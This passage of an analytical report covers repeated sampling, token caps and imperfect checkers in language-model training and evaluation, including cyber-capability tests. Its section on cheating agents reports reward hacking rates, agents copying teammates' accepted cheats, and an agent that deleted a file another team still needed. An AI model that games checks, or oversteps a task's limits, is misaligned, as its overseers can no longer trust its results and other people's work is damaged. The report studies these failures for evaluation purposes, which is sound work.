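All the reinforcement learning experiments here used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most training runs were short. They don't show what much longer training on far more varied problems would do to the pass@k curve.

### Rewarding success over several attempts

Ordinary training maximises the average p, which is pass@1. If someone plans to make k attempts, it seems more sensible to train for pass@k. The simplest way is to reward a group of k attempts as a whole if any of them succeeds. An attempt then gets credit only if it was the group's sole success, since otherwise the group would have succeeded without it. Exactly one of k attempts succeeds with probability

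kp(1 − p)^(k−1),

and this is the average weight that a problem receives in training. The weight is largest at p = 1/k. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives a weight of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5.

| Success rate p | Weight in GRPO without the division | Weight when training for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
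| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | practically 0 |

A problem with p = 0.5 counts 25 times as much as one with p = 0.01 under GRPO, but less than half as much under the pass@8 objective.

Decugis and colleagues compared many such weightings on 25,000 competitive programming problems, using two models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They fitted a power law to each model's pass@k curve as training went on. The exponent fell under every weighting except those based on pass@k, and models trained with those weightings also had the highest pass@100 at the end.

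When training for pass@k, however, most groups contain either no success or several, so they provide no training signal, and the estimates from the remaining groups are noisy. Training also gives little weight to problems of medium difficulty, where the model could improve steadily. In these experiments, the best results for both pass@1 and pass@100 came from concentrating training on problems with success rates between about 0.3 and 0.5.

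Decugis and colleagues therefore propose FADE, a method that changes the weighting during training. The weight is p(1 − p)^a, where p is the success rate, and it is largest at p = 1/(1 + a). FADE lowers a from 3 towards 1 as the model improves, so the favoured success rate moves from 0.25 towards 0.5. It also gives successes and failures equal weight at first, then gives failures more weight once the randomness of the model's output drops below a target, which slows the loss of variety. Failures don't get more weight from the start because training mainly against them eventually confines the model's changes to a single direction.

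With FADE, the smaller model reached its best pass@1 in 20,000 fewer steps than with the best fixed weighting, and the larger model did so in 2,000 fewer. On LiveCodeBench, FADE also gave higher pass@k than GRPO and the best fixed alternatives at every k shown.

### How many tokens to allow during training

Whether a group of attempts contains a success also depends on the token limit. Wachi and colleagues, who set up the token clock described earlier, define the relative budget of a problem as

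ξ = H / E[T],

where H is the limit and E[T] is the average number of tokens the model needs to reach a correct solution.

One of the paper's examples shows why this ratio matters. A solution requires K insights in sequence, and the waiting time for each is exponentially distributed. With K = 10, an attempt succeeds 0.03% of the time at ξ = 0.25, 3% at 0.5, 54% at 1 and 93% at 1.5. A group of eight attempts contains at least one success 0.2% of the time at 0.25, 23% at 0.5 and almost always at 1. Doubling the limit from a quarter to half of the average solution length therefore makes a useful group about a hundred times as likely.

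The theory has three regimes. When ξ is far below 1, successes are so rare that the number of attempts needed for learning grows without limit. Learning is most efficient when ξ is around 1. When ξ is large, nearly every attempt succeeds, and the model can only learn to finish sooner. It can still learn this because the theory gives earlier solutions a larger reward. With a reward of 0 or 1, the model would learn nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds. Training also shortens the solutions, which raises ξ and moves a problem from one regime to the next.

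In experiments with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the learning signal depended on ξ, the token limit divided by the average length of correct solutions. The signal was negligible when ξ was below 0.8 and strongest when it was about 1.5 to 1.8. Two of the models were trained with different limits and did best with ξ between 1.5 and 2. If correct solutions average 4,000 tokens, the limit should therefore be 6,000 to 8,000 tokens.

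The theory is of limited use for the hardest problems because it assumes that E[T] is finite. This excludes any problem on which some attempts would fail no matter how long they ran, and restarts matter most for those problems.

### A runtime distribution that training can change

Restart theory takes the distribution of running times as given and looks for the best cutoffs. This suits a randomised solver, whose distribution on a given problem is fixed once its designers have chosen the heuristic and the amount of randomness. But a language model's distribution depends on its training, including the cutoff used during training. An attempt that runs past that cutoff earns no reward, so the model learns to finish within it, and the best cutoff for the base model may be wrong for the trained one.

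Gomes and colleagues added randomness to deterministic solvers. Reasoning training does roughly the opposite when it pushes success rates towards 0 and 1, because it makes a model more like a deterministic solver. In the extreme case, every success rate p is 0 or 1, so pass@k equals pass@1 for every k and repeated sampling doesn't help.

Someone who has both the base model and the trained one can divide attempts between them. In the worked example, seven attempts solve 52% of problems with the base model and 50% with the trained model. One attempt with the trained model followed by six with the base model solves 71%, because the first attempt solves most of the problems that training made easy and the other six have a fair chance on the rest. Solver researchers call such a combination a portfolio.

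## When wrong answers pass the check

A Las Vegas algorithm stops only at a correct answer, so restart theory deals only with how soon it stops. A language model run in a loop stops at the first answer that passes a check, and the check can be wrong. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) mentions two common faults. Unit tests can miss edge cases, and checkers for maths problems often recognise only some of the valid answers.

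### Checker errors on one problem

Let f be the false-positive rate, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong attempt, and m the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a right one. An attempt is right and accepted with probability p(1 − m), and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

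The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, because every attempt at the problem has the same chances. If p = 0.01, f = 0.02 and m = 0, then on average 100 right answers and 198 wrong answers pass in 10,000 attempts, so 34% of the accepted answers are right.

More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't make the accepted answer more reliable. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that the chance of ending up with a right answer after k attempts is the share above multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes. In the example, the chance that something passes within 100 attempts is 95%, but the chance of ending up with a right answer is only 32%. With a perfect checker, the chance of ending up with a right answer would be 63%.

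False negatives do less harm on their own. If f = 0, every accepted answer is right, and a checker that rejects half of the right answers only doubles the number of attempts needed. If it rejects all of them, as with the GSM8K problem about horse races, no number of attempts is enough. When f is above zero, false negatives also make the accepted answers less reliable. In the example, m = 0.5 lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 34% to 20%.

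Wrong answers that pass can also mislead someone choosing a cutoff. Suppose 30% of attempts reach the right answer at 18,000 tokens, 3% give a wrong answer at 1,000 tokens that passes the check, and the rest never pass. With a cutoff of 18,000, it takes 53,000 tokens on average to get an accepted answer, and 91% of accepted answers are right. With a cutoff of 1,000, it takes 33,000 tokens, but every accepted answer is wrong. Someone who minimised the average number of tokens until an answer passes would therefore choose the shorter cutoff.

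### Why late successes are less reliable

Across a set of problems, the share of accepted answers that are right does depend on the number of attempts. The problems left after many rejections are mostly hard ones with a low p, and the formula gives a low share of right answers for these.

Under the Beta model, the average success rate after n rejections is still α/(α + β + n) if m = 0 and f is the same for every problem, because an attempt is then rejected with probability (1 − p)(1 − f), and the factor 1 − f affects all problems equally. Among the answers accepted on the next attempt, the share that is right is

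α / [α + f(β + n)].

With α = 0.5, β = 1 and f = 0.02, the probability that an accepted answer is correct is 96% on the first attempt, 50% after 24 rejections and 20% after 100. The table shows the totals if the model stops at the first accepted answer to each problem.

| Attempts allowed | Problems with an accepted answer | Accepted answer right | Accepted answer wrong | Solved with a perfect checker |
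|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7% | 33.3% | 1.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 77.9% | 70.6% | 7.3% | 73.0% |
| 30 | 91.3% | 78.5% | 12.8% | 84.0% |
| 100 | 98.8% | 81.0% | 17.8% | 91.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 81.2% | 18.8% | 97.2% |

An evaluator who scores the model with the same checker sees only the second column. Between 30 and 100 attempts, measured pass@k rises by 7.5 points, while the share of problems answered correctly rises by only 2.5. That share levels off at 81% because the checker sometimes accepts a wrong answer on a problem where the model would later have found a right one.

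The false positives give every problem at least a 2% chance of passing on each attempt, so the measured unsolved share eventually falls exponentially, even though the true share follows a power law. A measured solve rate that rises towards 100% faster than expected may therefore be a sign of a weak checker.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether late successes are less reliable. They had Qwen3-8B answer maths problems up to eight times and accepted any response whose final answer matched the reference. Three mathematics PhDs then examined 100 accepted responses from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a response came from. They judged 28% wrong when a success had come within the first two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. With only 100 responses per group, the difference between 28% and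 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large for that. Many of the responses judged wrong had the right final answer but faulty reasoning, which would matter less to a user who needs only the final number.

### Weak unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the problem for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They used the original unit tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, as the checker. They then ran accepted programs on much larger sets of tests to decide whether they were correct. Most models made at least 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem and 50 at each MBPP problem.

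One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. One model's function also converted every number to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate with a single attempt, so even unlimited attempts filtered by these tests could not match one attempt by GPT-4o.

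They then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does damage. Their simplest model divides problems into an easy group and a hard group. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they put 58% of problems in the easy group (p = 0.87) and 42% in the hard group (p = 0.13), and set f to 0.25. The table below shows what each attempt adds for 1,000 problems.

| Attempt | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
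|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 110 |
| 2 | 85 | 61 |
| 3 | 28 | 39 |

If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit from a right one, it is best to stop after two attempts, since the third does more harm than good. If the harm is ten times the benefit, it is best not to use the model at all. In simulations with real attempts on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues found that when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown.

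These small numbers depend on the penalty for a wrong program. If a wrong program is no worse than none, another attempt can never hurt, though it may help very little. The best number of attempts was also much higher for some model families, especially when the penalty was low, because their share of wrong programs rose more slowly with the number of attempts. The researchers could not explain the difference.

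In the same data, Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs passed the HumanEval tests more often, from 1.5% of the time for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the comparison with GPT-4o, because Iyengar's figures are the false-positive rate f, while that comparison concerned the share of accepted programs that are right, which also depends on p. For example, 88% of accepted programs would be right for a weak model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, compared with 97% for a strong one with p = 0.9 and f = 0.31. The strong model makes few mistakes, but they are harder to catch, so an estimate of f from an old model may be too low for a new one.

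Tests for larger software projects have similar gaps. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two in SWE-bench. Some tests never run the code that a fix changes, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. To close the second gap, the method generates plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, then adds tests that reject them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that some fixes were wrong even though they passed every test the developers had written. Of the clearly wrong fixes, 36.4% were wrong because they made additional changes to the program's behaviour. Tests can also be so specific that they reject correct fixes, according to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this field.

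### Language models as checkers

When there are no tests, another language model can judge the answers. Iyengar analysed eight such judges' verdicts on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to the MATH-500 problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the right answers but also 51% of the wrong ones. At those rates, an accepted answer to a problem with p = 0.1 is right only 17% of the time.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500 they often made the same ones, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority of nine randomly chosen verdicts raised the acceptance rate to 95.5% for right answers but also to 53.4% for wrong ones, so the final results barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Using nine verdicts instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers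 by a quarter and, when the model made 64 attempts, raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 points.

A system can also score all the attempts and submit the highest-scoring one. With a score that combined many weak checkers, this method correctly answered 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it correctly answered only about 43%, less than with a single judge's verdict. Neither method is reliably better, so both are worth trying on a sample of problems with known answers.

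A judge that is too strict reduces the number of bugs fixed when attempts are few. An agent with 32 billion parameters fixed 32.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, with one attempt per bug. When a judge discarded every fix it rated less than 50% likely to be correct, the agent's success rate fell to 25.1%, because the judge threw out good fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Strict judging became worthwhile with four or more attempts per bug.

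### Agents that cheat

An agent that can edit files and run programs may cheat by finding a way to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The estimates are rough. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

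How often models cheat also depends on the tasks. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where agents can skip a verification step or tamper with the code that scores them, the cheating rates of 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

If an agent cheats with probability 0.8% on every run, the chance of at least one cheat is 8% in 10 runs and 55% in 100. But the 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios. If all the cheating took place in one of them, the agent would cheat in 20% of its runs there. A hundred runs of that scenario would almost certainly include a cheat, but the chance averaged over all 25 scenarios would be only 4%. The true figure for 100 runs is between 4% and 55%, depending on how the cheating is spread. When the rate varies between scenarios, calculating from the average rate overstates the chance of at least one cheat, just as it overstates pass@k.

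For repeated sampling, it matters most whether agents cheat on problems they can't solve honestly. Suppose an agent solves a hard problem in 0.1% of runs and passes the check by cheating in 0.8%. Eight out of nine accepted answers then come from cheating, however many runs the agent makes. Gray Swan's rates can't be used directly in this calculation, because they also count behaviour that wouldn't fool a checker. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

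Cheating can also produce a right answer. In a review of past evaluations, the US standards institute NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for an agent that solves a task with information it was never meant to have. Checking the answer alone can't catch this, so someone has to examine how the agent reached it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming tasks, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Less obvious cases are harder to detect, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances.

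This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, which fails when agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents were told that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. A shared record of attempts can therefore raise the false-positive rate as the work goes on, and rejecting a cheat isn't enough if other agents can still read it.

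### Formal proofs

In formal mathematics, a model writes its proof in a language that a program can check step by step. Stroebl and colleagues class such proof checkers as free of false positives, since a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct. With f = 0, every accepted answer is right however small p is, even on problems where thousands of attempts have failed.

Suppose a model proves a theorem once in 100,000 attempts. With a proof checker, someone can run all 100,000 and trust whatever passes. If a program were equally hard to write and the unit tests passed one wrong program in 1,000, about 100 wrong programs would pass for every right one. Accepted answers are mostly right only while f, the fraction of wrong answers that pass, is smaller than p, the fraction of attempts that are right, so a checker for very hard problems has to be extremely accurate.

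A proof checker can reject a correct proof, for instance by running out of time, but then the model just needs more attempts, so the loop of model and checker is very nearly a Las Vegas algorithm. However, the checker can't confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. If a model translates the problem into formal language itself, it may state an easier theorem by mistake and correctly prove that instead.

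## What evaluations with capped attempts can show

Limits on attempts and tokens usually make a model look less capable than it is, while a check that accepts wrong answers makes it look more capable. Anyone who tests a model has to limit both attempts and tokens, so a failure may only mean that the model needed another attempt or a longer one.

### What repeated failure rules out

After n failed attempts, the usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. This value is

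1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this limit is about 3/n. The table gives the limit and the chance that a model with exactly that success rate would solve the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on p | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | practically 100% |
| 10 | 26% | practically 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | practically 100% |
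| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about once in four attempts. A hundred failures are still compatible with a success rate of 3%, but a model with that rate would have only about a one in ten trillion chance of failing 1,000 times in a row.

An evaluator may want to rule out success by someone who will make K attempts at a problem. Suppose the evaluator makes n attempts and all of them fail. At the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate per attempt, K attempts would all fail with probability 0.05^(K/n). To be 95% confident that K attempts have less than a 10% chance of success, the evaluator needs n to be about 28 times K. For K = 100, that means about 2,800 attempts on that one problem, all of them failures.

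Testing more problems can lower the limit on a model's average success rate, but not the limit for any single problem. If a model fails all five attempts at each of 100 problems, the limit on its average success rate is 0.6%, but its success rate on any single problem could still be as high as 45%. These limits also apply only to the prompts and tools used in the test. Better ones might raise the success rate, and finding them is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do.

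### Reliable, possible and affordable

The number of attempts needed depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A model is reliable at a task if it succeeds on almost every attempt, and pass@1 is the suitable measure of this because someone who relies on a model takes its first answer. Estimating pass@1 still takes many attempts, since even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a success rate of 74%.

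A task is possible for a model if p is above zero. One genuine success proves this, but failures alone can't rule it out, so the suitable k is the largest the evaluator can run. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities are often worded in terms of what is possible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems.

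For most decisions about risk, it matters more whether success is possible at a price someone would pay. The suitable k is then that person's budget divided by the cost of an attempt. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 an attempt, someone with $1,000 can make a hundred attempts, so pass@100 is the relevant figure.

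An evaluator who spends the same $1,000 on a hundred attempts and sees no success can conclude only that a success costs at least about $340 on average. In general, an evaluation with no successes shows that a success costs, on average, more than about a third of what the evaluator spent.

Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is the cutoff formula with money in place of tokens. AISI found that on difficult tasks, the cost per success first falls as the cap rises, because more attempts succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. The cost can also change quickly from one model to the next. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 security challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its successful runs were cheaper.

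For jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI already reports a curve over the number of attempts, n. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts, so its score is 1 − pass@n, where pass@n is the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. For instructions hidden in web pages or files, the card instead gives an average resistance of 99.79% per query. Like an average cheating rate, this figure doesn't show how likely at least one of many attacks is to succeed.

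### Larger token caps on cyber tasks

AISI and Irregular tested models from November 2025 or earlier on private sets of hacking tasks. AISI capped each attempt at 50 million tokens, and Irregular capped each at 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the agent acts and sees the result. When an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the software condensed the earlier part.

On AISI's tasks, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the cap added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, many of which levelled off early.

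The samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. AISI also notes that the gains may not extend to all software engineering, as suggested by results from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

AISI's cyber ranges are longer tests, in which an agent attacks a simulated network. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 hosts, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested both ranges on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. With the cap at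 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Its average was still rising at 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

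Ten attempts are enough to show that such an attack is possible, but they give only a rough estimate of how reliable it is. Three successes in ten are compatible with a success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. With intervals this wide, it hardly matters that Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 2 completions of The Last Ones in 10 attempts, while AISI's later post gives 3.

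### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the pattern holds outside hacking. It reports results for six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five other benchmarks, and adds AISI's data on hacking tasks and The Last Ones. The combined data cover 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026.

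Each model made ten attempts at every problem in the five main benchmarks. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. In five of the attempts, the software reported whether each answer was correct, while in the other five it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. To prevent endless repetition, the software stopped an attempt when another language model classified at least three submissions in a row as equivalent.

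The table shows what happened when the cap rose above the highest limit in common use. The last column covers the attempts with feedback.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | New cap, tokens | Average gain, points | Attempts stopped by the new cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 4.2% |
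| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 13.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.5% |

The gains varied widely between models, with a spread of about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. They also depend on the token budget used as the baseline. Published TerminalBench tests stop at between about 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens, and the 1.3-point gain is measured from the top of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, instead compares 1 million tokens with 10 million and reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks.

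McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as levelling off if, at the cap, it is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual limit. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving, the oldest had stalled at a low level, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one.

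On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Evaluations with this feedback suit coding or formal proofs, where users also have a checker. They are less informative about how someone would fare with an expert question they can't check.

Newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark in this comparison, which left out The Last Ones. They also solved tasks more consistently, except on HealthBench. Token savings were less widespread. The researchers counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two attempts solved it. A task that a model solves on 10% of attempts would meet this standard only 8% of the time with five attempts, the number used for the hacking tasks, but thirty attempts would solve it at least once 96% of the time. The standard therefore excludes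 lucky successes, but also many tasks that a model could solve if given more attempts.

### Task length and the measured pace of progress

A fixed cap affects long tasks most. AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed, on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The token count rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. That is a steeper rise than the fit gives, since under the fit a task 60 times as long needs only about 18 to 60 times as many tokens.

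Even the shortest successful attempts at long tasks used many tokens, so shorter attempts fail no matter how often they are repeated. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the estimated horizon on hacking tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the upward trend in horizons has been about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder reports from these results that the horizon doubles every 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens and every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million.

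The figures for the larger budget are less certain because only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation. Obstacles other than the cap also limit the horizon. If the cap were the only one, a budget 20 times as large would allow tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon grew only sevenfold.

### One long attempt or many short ones

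With a fixed total of tokens, an evaluator can run one long attempt or divide the tokens among several. Let Λ(t) be the hazard of success added up over the first t tokens of an attempt at a particular problem. An attempt of t tokens then fails with probability e^(−Λ(t)). With B tokens in total, one attempt fails with probability e^(−Λ(B)), and k attempts of B/k tokens all fail with probability e^(−k·Λ(B/k)). The short attempts are better if

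Λ(B/k) / (B/k) > Λ(B) / B,

that is, if the average hazard over the first B/k tokens is higher than the average over all B. As with solver restarts, a falling hazard favours short attempts and a rising one favours a single long attempt.

For many agent tasks, the hazard is probably zero at first, then rises and later falls. Suppose no attempt at a problem succeeds within 5 million tokens, 20% succeed by 10 million, 30% by 50 million and 35% by 100 million. The table shows the results of dividing 100 million tokens in different ways.

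| Attempts | Tokens per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 35% |
| 2 | 50 million | 51% |
| 10 | 10 million | 89% |
| 20 | 5 million | 0% |

We can't work out the best way to divide a token budget among attempts from the rising curves for whole sets of tasks. If each task needed a fixed number of tokens, and these numbers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the success rate would rise with the logarithm of the cap, as AISI found. But splitting the budget would only lose successes, because an attempt shorter than the task requires never succeeds. To find the best division, we have to compare different divisions on the same tasks.

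McFadyen and colleagues used their recorded attempts to compare one attempt at the full cap with ten attempts at a tenth of the cap each.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total tokens at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
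| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

On the two question-and-answer benchmarks, ten attempts did better than one at all but the smallest token budgets. On the other three, ten attempts did better only once each had roughly 0.5 to 3 million tokens. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of the six models did worse with ten attempts, though that result comes from only 12 problems.

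The comparison is somewhat unfair to the long attempts, because many of them ended early when the model kept repeating an answer. They left much of their budget unused, while ten attempts could use more of it. Grading errors may also explain part of the HealthBench gain. When the researchers checked the grading model against two stronger models, its score was more than 0.2 too high on 17% of submissions and more than 0.2 too low on 18%. They argue that such errors cancel out, but they don't when one high score among ten attempts counts as a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, so that gain is more trustworthy.

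Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, look for the best division directly. They ran four coding agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly, for up to 100 million tokens per session. Solutions to such problems are scored rather than marked right or wrong, so the researchers compared results using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

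Independent attempts provide a simple baseline for comparison. If one group has n attempts and another has m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best. The odds that the first group has the best attempt are therefore n to m, which is a lead of 400·log₁₀(n/m) Elo points. Using ten times as many tokens on independent attempts adds 400 points, whatever the distribution of scores.

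Within a single session, several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase, but all four eventually fell below that rate. Liu and colleagues propose ending each session when its rate drops to 400 for the last time. This is roughly when the average hazard since the start of the session stops rising, which is also the stopping point given by the inequality above.

For the agent Kimi Code on one packing problem, the stopping point came at 38 million tokens, so the rule divides 100 million tokens into three sessions. Together, the three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones, which correspond to win rates of about 82% and 89%. Liu and colleagues suggest that progress slows because an agent commits early to one approach and then only refines it, much as early errors trap reasoning models. But the rule is hard to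 use in advance, because the stopping point for a whole benchmark did not predict the one for this problem.

Feedback during an attempt can also favour longer attempts. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks, comparing independent attempts with a single run that revised its code after feedback, at equal token budgets. With 1,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 80.0% of the tasks and the single run solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 77.8% and the single run solved 93.3%.

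An evaluator doesn't have to decide beforehand how to divide tokens among attempts. If they run ten attempts of 100 million tokens each and record when each success occurs, they can also work out what ten attempts of 10 million tokens would have achieved. They can't work out the results of longer attempts from shorter ones. This method works as long as the model isn't told its budget, since it might plan differently for a shorter one.

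### The limits that laboratories disclose

Many published results lack the information needed for such comparisons. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources up to May 2026 that describe how developers and others ran these benchmarks. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 56% did not give the number of attempts per problem.

Companies varied in which limits they disclosed, even from one benchmark to another. In one announcement, Anthropic gave the token limit (1 million per task), the time limit and the number of attempts (five) for Mythos Preview's TerminalBench result, but none of these for SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 gave no limits for either benchmark. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro specified a single attempt on SWE-Bench Pro but no token limit. The research group Epoch AI stated its token limit for FrontierMath but raised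 it from 100,000 to 1 million during 2025, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

Recent reports often specify a reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model thinks, instead of a number of tokens. Unless otherwise noted, the scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are averages of five attempts at maximum effort, according to Digital Applied (2026). On one coding benchmark, Fable 5's score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum. But on Vending-Bench, which simulates running a small business, it did best at "high" effort rather than maximum.

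An average over five attempts estimates pass@1 and suits a claim about reliability, but it doesn't show how often at least one of the five would succeed. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes both kinds of figure from OpenAI for SRE-Bench. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had the same success rate on every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts. Comparing the two figures therefore shows that most of the tasks Sol failed at first were much harder for it than average.

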